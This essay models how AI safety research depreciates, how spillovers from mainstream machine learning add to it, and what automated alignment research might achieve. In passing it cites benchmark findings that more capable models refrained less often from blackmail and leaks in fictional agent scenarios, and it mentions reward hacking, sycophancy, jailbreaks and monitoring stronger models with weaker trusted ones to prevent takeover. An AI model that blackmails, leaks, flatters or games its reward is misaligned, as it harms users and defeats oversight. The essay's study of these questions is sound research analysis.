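Older descriptions of the problems have lasted better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, listed five, according to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). One was scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems whose work is too complex or plentiful for people to check. Silva and Oduro found 113 papers from 2020 to 2025 that were mainly about it. Another was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023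 that agents built on language models would be less prone to this. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) disputes their optimism because such agents share the weaknesses of their underlying language models.

Learning from human preferences survived a much bigger change in technology. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and game-playing agents. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, a second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the agent was trained to score well on those predictions. Developers later trained chatbots in much the same way, using pairs of written answers instead of clips. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) credits preference models, and variants based on written rules or principles, with making language models safer.

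The method carried over, but the trained agents and the comparisons of their clips did not. A chatbot's safety training may not last either. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) warns that training a model further, even on harmless data, can make it less safe. Developers may therefore have to repeat the safety training, though they can reuse the existing method.

Research on sparse autoencoders lost value for a different reason. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into many components, and researchers hope that each will match a concept people can understand. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether these components could help detect harmful requests. They compared the components with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of the model's activity.

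The probes were nearly perfect, even on new datasets with unfamiliar tricks for disguising a request. A single autoencoder component couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 components together could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probes on the new datasets. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Because other groups had also reported disappointing results, the team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It kept them as a tool, partly because they had helped to find flaws in its own data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods may work equally well for that purpose. The team's project also showed how well probes that need little compute can work, which could help developers monitor their models.

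In this case the AI systems hadn't changed. Researchers had tried an approach and found it less useful than they had hoped. Estimates of how much effort a problem needs usually allow for such disappointments, so anyone who subtracts this work from the effort stock counts the same failure twice unless they also subtract it from the estimated difficulty.

The next change in technology could make much more work obsolete, because so much of the field now studies one kind of system. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that researchers concentrate on language models because these are the most generally capable systems and because future agents and robots may also rely on them. Much of the present work could last if those agents and robots do rely on language models, but a large share could lose its value at once if they don't.

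### Adding depreciation to the model

The depreciation rate, δ, is the fraction of the effort stock that stops being useful each year. If S is the number of researchers at work, the stock changes at the rate

dR/dt = S − δR

Each researcher adds one researcher-year of work per year to the stock of useful research, R, and obsolescence removes δR per year. When δ is 0.3, half of any year's work is obsolete after 2.3 years. With S researchers, the stock levels off at S/δ, where new work just replaces what becomes obsolete. For 1,000 researchers, that is about 3,300 researcher-years. If nothing became obsolete, they would accumulate 10,000 in ten years.

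By the deadline T, a unit of work done at time t has shrunk to e^(−δ(T−t)) units. Under logarithmic returns, its value is

value of work done at time t = k × e^(−δ(T−t)) / R(T)

The table applies this formula to a field of 1,000 researchers. In every row except the first, the field has existed long enough for its stock to reach a steady level.

| Depreciation rate | Effort stock at the deadline | Value of a researcher-year done one year before | Five years before | Ten years before |
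|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after ten years of work | 10,000 | k/10,000 | k/10,000 | k/10,000 |
| 0.15 | 6,700 | k/7,700 | k/14,000 | k/30,000 |
| 0.3 | 3,300 | k/4,500 | k/15,000 | k/67,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | k/3,300 | k/24,000 | k/300,000 |

Depreciation makes early work less valuable but late work more valuable, because late work adds to a smaller surviving stock. At a depreciation rate of 0.3, a researcher-year in the last 3.7 years before the deadline is worth more than the k/10,000 it would be worth without depreciation, and an earlier one is worth less. The overall effect is still negative. A stock of 3,300 is about 1.6 doublings short of 10,000, so if each doubling adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, obsolescence lowers that chance by about 8 points.

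Depreciation also changes what it takes to double the stock. Once the stock has settled, another ten years of work by the same number of people won't increase it, and doubling it requires twice as many people. This gives some support to 80,000 Hours' practice of scoring a problem by its current staff or spending instead of its cumulative effort. If staff grow by 21 percent a year, as McAleese estimates for technical safety research, a depreciation rate of 0.3 eventually leaves a stock equal to about two years of current work, compared with about five years without depreciation.

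Nobody has measured δ for AI safety. Economists who study business R&D commonly assume 0.15, and the US national accounts use rates from about 0.1 for drugs to 0.4 for computers. But these rates describe how quickly research stops earning money for the company that paid for it, which can happen because competitors copy the results. Copying makes a safety method more useful, so the commercial rates may be too high for safety research. They may also be too low, because AI changes faster than most industries.

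A constant rate of obsolescence also poorly describes a sudden change in technology. Suppose a field does 10,000 researcher-years of work, a new kind of AI makes 80 percent of it useless, and researchers do another 4,000 before the deadline. That leaves a final stock of 6,000 useful researcher-years. A researcher-year from before the change is worth 0.2k/6,000, or k/30,000, and one from after it is worth k/6,000. Without the change, each would have been worth k/14,000.

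Early work that applied equally well to both kinds of AI would also be worth k/6,000, five times as much as typical early work. This supports funding some research that doesn't depend on how language models work, provided it is about as useful in other respects. If researchers had no time to do any work after the change, early work would be worth k/10,000, the same as if the change had never happened, because the smaller stock would make up for the loss.

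### When the required level of safety rises

More capable AI can make the safety problem harder even if all past research remains valid. AI companies' safety policies reflect this. Silva and Oduro describe how these policies set capability thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one.

Some methods also weaken when capabilities rise quickly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones. These methods would be less effective if the stronger models were much more capable than the trusted ones. Greater capability does not by itself bring better defences, either. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* reported in 2025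 that larger language models were no more resistant to attacks than smaller ones.

To put this in the logarithmic model, let G be the factor by which the effort required for success has grown:

chance of success = k ln(R/G) + constant

Each doubling of the requirement cancels out a doubling of the effort stock. Suppose each doubling of the stock raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the requirement doubles every two years, and the stock grows by 21 percent a year with no depreciation. Growth in effort adds about 1.4 points a year and the rising requirement subtracts 2.5, so the chance of success falls by about 1.1 points a year.

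A rising requirement lowers the chance of success, but the next researcher-year is still worth k/R as long as effort stays within the range of plausible difficulties. Unlike depreciation, a rising requirement gives no reason to prefer late work to early work. But if someone knows roughly how much effort success requires, an increase can leave the field so far short of the target that a little more work makes almost no difference.

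Among the mature fields, crop research may be the closest parallel to safety research, because breeders need new varieties just to keep yields steady as pests adapt. Chip makers did not need further research to keep a transistor density they had reached in 1990, even if customers wanted more by 2000.

A new kind of AI could also move the requirement in either direction. Forethought suggests that today's systems may be unusually safe because they learn a lot about human values from human text. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would probably be much harder to teach. If developers switched to such systems, they could make existing methods obsolete and also raise the requirement.

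### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes depreciation in a model of how quickly funders should spend their money. The model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants the best chance of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

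Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over how companies develop AI, or save the money and earn interest. The stock of research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. With the default inputs, it changes at the rate

yearly change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 × R^α − 0.03R

The exponent of 0.3 gives steep diminishing returns within a year, so doubling spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. The value of α depends on whether research is parallel or serial. A positive α means past research makes new research cheaper, perhaps by splitting the problem into parts that many people can work on at once. A negative α means new research gets more expensive, because progress depends on a few bottlenecks or newcomers have more to learn. Cook, who chose the inputs, couldn't tell which effect was stronger and set α to zero.

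The equation for influence is similar, with an exponent of 0.2 and a much higher depreciation rate of 0.25, because a company that listens to the funder may fall behind its rivals. Competition also makes influence more expensive. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2 percent as much.

The model combines research and influence into one measure of preparedness, P, then converts that into a chance of success with an S-shaped curve:

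chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

P₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The best spending plan maximizes the average chance of success, weighted by how likely AGI is to arrive in each year. The model also discounts later success by 2 percent a year, mainly to account for the risk of other catastrophes.

Cook and Corlouer tried three median dates for the arrival of AGI, which reflect expectations in 2022, when the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. They also tried three levels of difficulty, with a 25, 10 or 4 percent chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The table shows how much the model's measure of success improves over spending a constant 4 percent of the money each year.

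| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The best plans spent between about 5 and 35 percent of the money each year until 2030, split fairly evenly between research and influence. Funders at the time were spending at most 3 percent. The best rates were highest when the problem was hard and the deadline was early. If a hard problem had a late deadline, the funder did better by saving money to climb the steep part of the S-curve later.

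Some other results were less intuitive. The best spending schedule was faster than the default for both serial research (α = −0.5) and parallel research (α = 0.5), and Cook and Corlouer hadn't yet explained the serial case. They also added a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows that AGI is imminent. Being able to spend 10 percent of the money in the last six months improved the result by 36 percent and also made faster spending beforehand worthwhile.

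Returns to money in this model are not logarithmic. Cook and Corlouer varied the starting budget around a default of $4 billion, and each tenfold increase raised the measure of success by a different amount:

| Increase in the starting budget | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| $4 million to $40 million | 1 |
| $40 million to $400 million | 5 |
| $400 million to $4 billion | 23 |
| $4 billion to $40 billion | 35 |

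Logarithmic returns would have made all four gains equal. The value of an extra dollar still fell as the budget grew, but more slowly than it would under logarithmic returns. This pattern follows from the assumed S-curve and is not evidence about real research.

When Cook allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. The best plan with a single change of rate was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These figures came from a small number of simulations, but they are much lower than the 35 percent in the most urgent case.

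A second model separated capacity that grows, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work that becomes obsolete at a rate of 0.5. The funder could build up capacity, then use it to produce direct work. For median arrival dates of 2040 and 2050, the best plan initially used no more than about 3 percent of capacity a year on direct work, compared with 5 to 10 percent for 2030.

The inputs are the weakest part of both models. The main model has about 40, and Cook spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The depreciation rate for research is probably too low for a field focused on language models. Cook guessed that 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Over 28 years, that implies a rate between 0.04 and 0.16, but the calculation used 38 years and the model used 0.03. At 0.03, 74 percent of a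 year's work is still useful a decade later, compared with 20 percent at 0.16.

Cook and Corlouer considered the model's main weakness to be that it leaves out safety research by people the funder doesn't pay. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, that advances in AI don't speed up safety research, and that returns to spending stay the same over time. Its numerical method doesn't always find the best plan. The model allows for old research becoming obsolete, but it fixes the level of preparedness needed for success, so more capable AI can't raise that level.

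### The case for early work

Depreciation is a reason to wait, and so is not knowing what will be useful. Ord made the second argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) and called the problem nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might later find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and a tenfold loss over that period corresponds to a depreciation rate of about 0.08 per year.

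Ord argued that some kinds of work other than specific research are worth more the sooner people do them, such as choosing a better direction, acquiring skills and recruiting others. An early hour of recruitment might lead to a hundred hours of later work, at least until the most interested people have joined. In the example with a depreciation rate of 0.3, a researcher-year of direct work five years before the deadline is worth k/15,000. Training others that year is better if it adds more than 0.3 researcher-years of work in the final year, which a good mentor could easily achieve.

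Early research can serve these purposes too. It can show which approaches are promising, make the field credible to other academics, and give donors something concrete to support. For example, Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders gave other researchers a reason to reconsider what they work on, which is more useful the earlier it comes. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last reason for starting early, and didn't know how many years ahead such work would need to begin.

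Cotton-Barratt replied in 2015 that Ord's advice to leave direct work until later overlooks the chance that AI arrives early. Only people already at work can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will be able to prepare for a late one. Those already at work also have a better idea of what would help in that case, because early systems will be more like the ones they know. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoid such work because it will probably look like a waste of time afterwards, even if it was a sensible precaution.

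Depreciation strengthens this argument. In a field of constant size whose stock of useful research has levelled off, that stock is the same whether the deadline is two years away or ten, so diminishing returns no longer favour the early scenario. But at a depreciation rate of 0.3 a year, today's work is worth 11 times as much if the deadline comes in two years rather than ten, because much more of it will still be useful.

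How much to discount plans for distant scenarios depends partly on how nearsighted people are, which may be measurable. *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a grant for Cotton-Barratt's research, describes a plan to estimate this nearsightedness from past predictions about how to deal with coming problems. Someone could similarly estimate how quickly safety research depreciates by asking researchers which results from 2016 or 2020 safety papers they still use.

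In a 2026 essay, Ord estimates that there is about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years. A project that takes five years to pay off, such as writing a book, therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for transformative AI arriving early, but suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or longer.

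Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start direct work immediately probably do the most good by preparing for AI to automate its own research within a few years. It says funders may do more good by preparing for this to happen around 2035, because organisations need time to train enough people to use large sums well.

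## Counting safety progress that comes from mainstream machine learning

Obsolescence reduces the stock of useful effort below the running total of safety research, but work outside the field adds to it. Engineers trying to stop a product from inventing facts, or to make it work as reliably in a hospital as it did in the laboratory, may solve part of a safety problem without thinking about catastrophe. Such progress is a spillover from work with other aims.

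To include spillovers, split the effort stock in two:

R = D + θM

D is dedicated safety effort, M is effort in mainstream machine learning, and θ is the fraction of a mainstream researcher-year that helps safety. (M counts people here, though AI systems now do some of the work too.)

Suppose D is 1,000 researcher-years, M is 200,000 and θ is 1 percent. Mainstream work then adds 2,000 to the stock, for a total of 3,000. Under logarithmic returns, the next dedicated researcher-year is worth k/3,000, a third of the k/1,000 we would get by counting only D.

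| θ | Effort stock | Value of the next dedicated researcher-year, compared with counting D alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 83% |
| 0.3% | 1,600 | 63% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 33% |
| 3% | 7,000 | 14% |
| 10% | 21,000 | 5% |

The value changes by a factor of more than 17 over this range. Mainstream work contributes more than dedicated work once θ exceeds 0.5 percent, or about one useful day per researcher per year. Nobody could measure θ that precisely by observing machine learning researchers.

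The last column equals D/R, the share of all useful work that dedicated researchers do, so someone who can estimate that share directly doesn't need to know M or θ.

The formula also assumes that mainstream work can replace dedicated work. This assumption fails if preventing catastrophe requires solving several problems and mainstream researchers solve only some of them. Spillovers from mainstream work can then make a dedicated researcher more valuable. For example, there might be three necessary problems, each with an independent 25 percent chance of being solved. If mainstream researchers were certain to solve one, extra work on either of the others would be worth four times as much.

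### An estimate of academia's contribution

In 2020 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to estimate how much academics contribute to safety by accident. The author began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated what share of their work was relevant. In slightly rearranged form, the calculation was

relevant share = L × (S + C × O)

S is the share of AI research devoted to the safety of present systems, and C is the share devoted to making systems more capable. O is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps make present systems safe. L is the fraction of work on the safety of present systems that will still help with far more capable ones. The author assumed a unit of this work was 80 percent less effective than a unit of dedicated work.

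For example, if S is 10 percent, C is 90 percent, O is 10 percent and L is 20 percent, the relevant share is 3.8 percent and θ is about 0.8 percent. L multiplies everything else, so, as the author acknowledged, θ is zero if the problems of present and future systems have nothing in common, however much safety work academics do.

The author concluded that academia contributes at least as much to AI safety as the dedicated field, to within an order of magnitude. He or she was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had low confidence in the numbers. The estimate left out industry, whose published research the author put at about a tenth of academia's.

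Academics could contribute a large share of safety progress even if θ is very small. The dedicated field had only about 100 researchers at the time, so a θ of about 0.1 percent would have been enough for academics to match its contribution. Dedicated researchers would then have done half of the useful work, and an extra one would have been worth half as much as a count of D alone suggests. A critic in the comments thought that dedicated researchers did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value, which would make an extra one worth 70 percent as much. The difference between these estimates is small compared with the uncertainty about k.

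Both figures were impressions. The author had found nine relevant academic results from two decades, but judged them less significant than two results that dedicated researchers produced in 2019 alone. Another commenter wondered how much less useful research is when the people doing it aren't thinking about catastrophe, and could imagine a loss of anywhere from 10 to 98 percent.

A paper's topic is also a poor guide. One reader, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, had to build more models to catch unusual scans and check that each image showed the right body part. The reader argued that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve such problems, so dedicated researchers don't need to. But the reader also thought that at least 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions did almost nothing to reveal how the models work.

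One commenter raised a more basic objection, expecting returns to general academic work to diminish much faster than returns to dedicated safety work. As machine learning grows, it branches into new specialties, most of which have little to do with safety. General tools and theory help at first, but the remaining problems increasingly need someone who is trying to solve them.

If that is right, θ falls as M grows. Suppose the useful part of mainstream work rises with the square root of M. When M grows from 200,000 to 800,000, the useful part rises from 2,000 to 4,000. A constant θ of 1 percent would give 8,000. With D still at 1,000, the stock is 5,000 instead of 9,000, so the usual formula undervalues the next dedicated researcher by almost half.

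People also disagree about whether mainstream researchers will fix problems or only hide them. In one online exchange, a sceptic pointed to image generators that made convincing pictures but never produced whole categories of images they had trained on. Researchers had stopped paying attention to an older measure that would have exposed the gap, and later patches only partly closed it. Someone replied that most users wanted a few good pictures, so developers had little reason to care, and that they would act differently if a flaw were clearly dangerous. On that view, θ will rise as evidence of danger accumulates, provided the evidence comes before a catastrophe.

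### Scoring only direct effort

80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, by people consciously working on a problem, from indirect effort, by everyone else who happens to help. It thinks most progress against ageing, for instance, has probably come from biomedical research with other aims. Because indirect effort is hard to measure, 80,000 Hours accounts for it in the solvability score. It reasons that other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches, so doubling direct effort will solve less of the problem.

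This correction works at any one time. Suppose that doubling all useful effort would solve 5 percent of the problem. In the worked example, doubling D raises the stock from 3,000 to 4,000 researcher-years, which solves 2.1 percent. That is 0.0021 percent for each of the 1,000 extra researcher-years, close to the 0.0024 percent that k/R gives for the next researcher-year. Dividing the full 5 percent by all 3,000 researcher-years gives 0.0017 percent each. The two methods roughly agree, as 80,000 Hours says they should if people apply them consistently.

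Mixing them causes larger errors. Someone who takes 5 percent from a general argument about doublings of total effort, then divides it by the number of dedicated researchers alone, gets 0.005 percent, twice the right answer. If θ is 10 percent, the same mistake overstates a researcher's value by a factor of almost 15.

The correction also goes out of date, because with spillovers a single solvability estimate no longer applies at every field size. If D grows tenfold while the mainstream contribution, M, stays at 2,000, doubling D solves 4.4 percent of the problem instead of 2.1 percent. If M grows tenfold instead, doubling D solves only 0.3 percent. The neglectedness score doesn't change in the second case because direct effort hasn't changed, so anyone who reuses the old solvability score overvalues an extra researcher about sixfold.

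A commenter on the 2020 estimate pointed out that nearly every cause receives indirect help, so counting it lowers AI safety's rank only if AI safety gets more than other causes do. This is a fair point about rankings, but leaving out indirect help still skews estimates of how much risk one researcher removes.

### Which safety problems improve with capability

A single θ hides large differences between problems. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for these differences by checking whether more capable language models also score better on safety tests.

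The researchers combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into one score, a weighted average with weights chosen to make the models' scores differ as much as possible. For the chat models studied, that score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the 12 results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. In every row of the table, a higher test score means a safer model.

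| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Having confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
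| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the first four safety tests measured capability about as well as the capability tests did. Ren and colleagues found that around half of all the safety tests were closely tied to capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains, and advised safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow.

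These correlations don't measure θ. A ranking takes no account of how much safer the better models are. Developers with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case dedicated work deserves some of the credit. (That can't be the whole explanation for TruthfulQA, where the correlation was still 0.70 among models that hadn't yet had chat training.)

Some of the tests also measure little of the underlying safety problem. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages, but a model that answers them correctly has not become easier to supervise. A high correlation on this test is therefore no reason to expect mainstream researchers to solve scalable oversight.

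The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of problem. The Brier score, a common way to grade probability estimates, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it rewards both accuracy and well-judged confidence. Calibration error, which measures only how well judged the confidence is, had a correlation of 0.20.

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that a model's knowledge of ethics improves with capability, while how it tends to behave may not. Most later evidence fits this distinction. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models as planners for robots. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, but a measure of safety awareness ranged only from 37.6 to 56.9 percent. As models grew, safety awareness improved about 17 percent as fast as planning ability. This ratio is closer than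 a correlation to what is needed to estimate θ, because it compares the sizes of the gains.

In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents are inclined towards dangerous actions, the correlation between capability and safety was about 0.10. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' scores on knowledge tests with their behaviour as agents. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but refrained less often from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the number of models rose from 21 to 40.

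Correlations from small panels of models can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the pattern disappeared across 18 models. They also found that models from different companies differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety, but the data can't establish the cause.

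Comparing models from the same developer removes some of that difference. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower. Each of two upgrades from Gemini 3 Flash added about 0.6 points for capability and at most 0.11 for avoiding harm.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), however, found that more capable models, especially the proprietary ones, were generally safer when operating a computer through long tasks. It suggests safety training as one likely reason, so the result doesn't show that capability alone was enough to make them safer.

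Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran the broadest follow-up, with 53 models and 56 tests. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability more closely than they tracked other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models did worse. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024. One widely used bias test behaved more like a reasoning test. One question is who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

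An extra researcher's choice of problem can matter more than the average θ. Suppose safety consists of two equally important problems, each with 500 dedicated researcher-years behind it, and mainstream work adds 20,000 researcher-years to the first and nothing to the second. Treating safety as one field values the next researcher-year at k/21,000. But if each problem accounts for half of k, that year is worth k/41,000 on the first problem and k/1,000 on the second. Counting only D, the 1,000 dedicated researcher-years, therefore gives the right value for the neglected problem.

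Negative correlations don't fit the formula. With D at 1,000 and M at 200,000, a θ of −0.5 percent would cancel all the safety work ever done. It makes more sense to treat capability research as raising the effort success requires, which lowers the chance of success but usually leaves the next researcher-year worth k/R.

### When safety research speeds up capabilities

Safety research also spills over into capabilities. There is no market for a cleaning robot that sometimes harms babies or rips open cushions to look for dust, so teaching it what its owners care about makes it both safer and more useful. Optimistically, companies can't sell very capable systems until they solve such problems, so they will pay for the research themselves. But solving them for weak systems may bring stronger ones sooner.

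The cost of lost time is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the deadline arrives when mainstream research reaches a certain total, and the world does 200 researcher-years of mainstream work for each one of dedicated safety work. If a safety researcher-year also advances capabilities by as much as c mainstream researcher-years, it brings the deadline forward and costs the field c/200 researcher-years of safety work:

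net addition to safety effort = 1 − c/200

A safety researcher who advances capabilities as much as a typical machine learning researcher loses only half a percent of their value this way. To do net harm, their work would have to advance capabilities more than 200 times as much as the typical researcher's. Most safety research surely doesn't, but a rare success might. Learning from human preferences helped to turn language models into popular products, which attract investment that this calculation leaves out.

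A second danger is that research makes a system look safe enough to release when it isn't. Suppose that without some piece of research, there is a 20 percent chance that a developer releases a system and a 50 percent chance that a released system causes a catastrophe, for a total risk of 10 percent. The research lowers the risk after release to 30 percent but raises the chance of release to 60 percent, so the total risk rises to 18 percent. Research is most likely to increase risk in this way if the problem is very hard, developers don't realise it, and failures give no warning. If failures emerge gradually, weaker systems will reveal the remaining faults, and partial solutions will do more good.

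The few companies that build leading language models benefit directly from stopping the models from making racist remarks, so they would probably do much of that work anyway. Outside researchers who do it for them add little to safety and free the companies' staff for other projects. Abstract theory that applies to many kinds of system is less likely to get done without outside support.

Ren and colleagues give another reason to doubt the count of D. People may label research as safety work because a safety team did it, because a company wants good publicity, or because a grant requires it. If a third of the 1,000 dedicated researcher-years were really capabilities research, the stock at a θ of 1 percent would fall from 3,000 to about 2,670. Each researcher doing real safety work would then be worth 12 percent more. But a funder who couldn't tell the two kinds of research apart would get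 about 25 percent less from an average recruit, before counting any harm from the capabilities research.

### Spillovers in the chip data

Chip research benefits from outside work too, such as advances in materials science. Bloom and colleagues divided the growth in chip density by semiconductor research alone, so any outside help raised the productivity they measured. Measured productivity still fell, so they didn't consider spillovers a problem for their conclusion.

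The estimated size of the fall in productivity could still be wrong if the contribution from outside research changed. Suppose outside research contributed as much as the industry's own research in 1971 and almost nothing by 2014. Total useful effort would then have grown 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and productivity would have fallen by a factor of 9. Bloom and colleagues knew of no evidence that outside research had contributed more at the start.

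Leaving out spillovers is much riskier when estimating the value of adding another researcher. In the example with a θ of 1 percent, mainstream researchers do two-thirds of the useful work, so dividing progress on a safety problem by dedicated effort alone would give each dedicated researcher three times the credit they deserved. Rising scores on a test like TruthfulQA could make safety research look highly productive even if most of the gains came from larger models.

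The chip study offers a rough way to estimate how much of a company's work bears on a particular problem. In some calculations, Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Researchers could similarly trace the safety methods that developers use back to the papers that introduced them, and count how many came from mainstream research. This would estimate the dedicated share of useful work, D/R, for current safety methods, but not for unsolved problems.

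## Large increases in effort from automated alignment research

Mainstream machine learning might multiply the stock of useful safety effort by three or ten, while AI systems that do safety research could multiply it by hundreds or thousands. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this automated alignment research as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the version the paper examines, AI agents gradually take over research on making the next generation of agents safe.

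### Ten doublings of effort

A thousandfold increase in the effort stock is about ten doublings. If each doubling removes 5 percent of the remaining risk, ten of them leave 0.95^10, or 60 percent, of the original risk. At 10 percent per doubling, they leave 35 percent. A risk of 10 percent would therefore fall to 6 or 3.5 percent. (Both rates come from a forum commenter's supposition, so these results are no better founded than that.)

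Someone who uses the logarithmic model to express ignorance could expect more or less than this. Suppose a problem might need anything up to 1 million researcher-years, each doubling of effort up to that limit is equally likely to solve it, and people have put in 1,000 without success. A thousandfold increase is then certain to solve it. If the upper limit is 100 billion researcher-years instead, the chance is 38 percent.

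Records from mature fields can't show whether logarithmic returns would hold over ten doublings of research effort, because they cover much smaller increases. Chip research grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and research across the US economy has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. Each increase amounts to between four and five doublings over several decades, whereas AI might bring about ten in a few years.

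The speed of an increase in effort matters because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The table shows what a thousandfold increase in nominal effort, measured in researcher-years, would achieve if useful effort grows as a power of nominal effort. Bloom and colleagues tried a power of 0.75 for chips, and Cook and Corlouer assumed a power of 0.3 for research spending within a year.

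| Useful effort grows with | Doublings of useful effort | Risk left at 5% per doubling | Risk left at 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal effort | 10 | 60% | 35% |
| Its three-quarter power | 7.5 | 68% | 45% |
| Its square root | 5 | 77% | 59% |
| Its 0.3 power | 3 | 86% | 73% |

A shortage of computing power could have the same effect as duplication. If useful work is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the computing power for their experiments, a thousand times as many researchers with the same computers would do only about 32 times as much work. Companies that automate AI capabilities research will also want those computers.

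Some steps also have to happen in order, such as waiting to see how a system behaves over months of use. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the resulting limit:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that extra researchers can't speed up, and N is the factor by which the number of researchers grows. If s is 10 percent, having a thousand times as many researchers makes the work go 9.9 times as fast, and adding even more could never make it go more than ten times as fast. A 9.9-fold speedup equals 3.3 doublings, which would leave 84 or 71 percent of the risk.

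Automation would probably also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If more capable AI raised the effort needed for safety a thousandfold, that increase would cancel out all ten doublings.

### The value of human work

Suppose people will have done 10,000 researcher-years of safety work by the deadline, and AI systems will have added the equivalent of another million. Under logarithmic returns, one more human researcher-year is then worth k/1,010,000, about a hundredth of the k/10,000 it would be worth without the AI work. If each doubling of total work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, the value falls further because less risk remains, to about 1/140 of its value without the AI work at 5 percent per doubling and 1/200 at 10 percent.

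This affects research that people do today, since the formula uses the total effort by the deadline. Some of today's work will also be obsolete by then. But nobody knows whether AI will do so much research in time, so we should average the value of extra work over both cases, as with uncertain deadlines. If the surge has an even chance of happening, a human researcher-year keeps about half its value, nearly all of it from the case where the surge doesn't happen. Even if the chance is 90 percent, it keeps about a ninth of its value. A hundredfold discount makes sense only for someone who is almost certain that the surge will happen.

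These calculations add AI work to human work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which people direct and judge AI systems much as professors supervise graduate students. In that model, people get more out of the systems the better they understand the subject. The post suggests that expertise people build today could produce ten times as much research output later.

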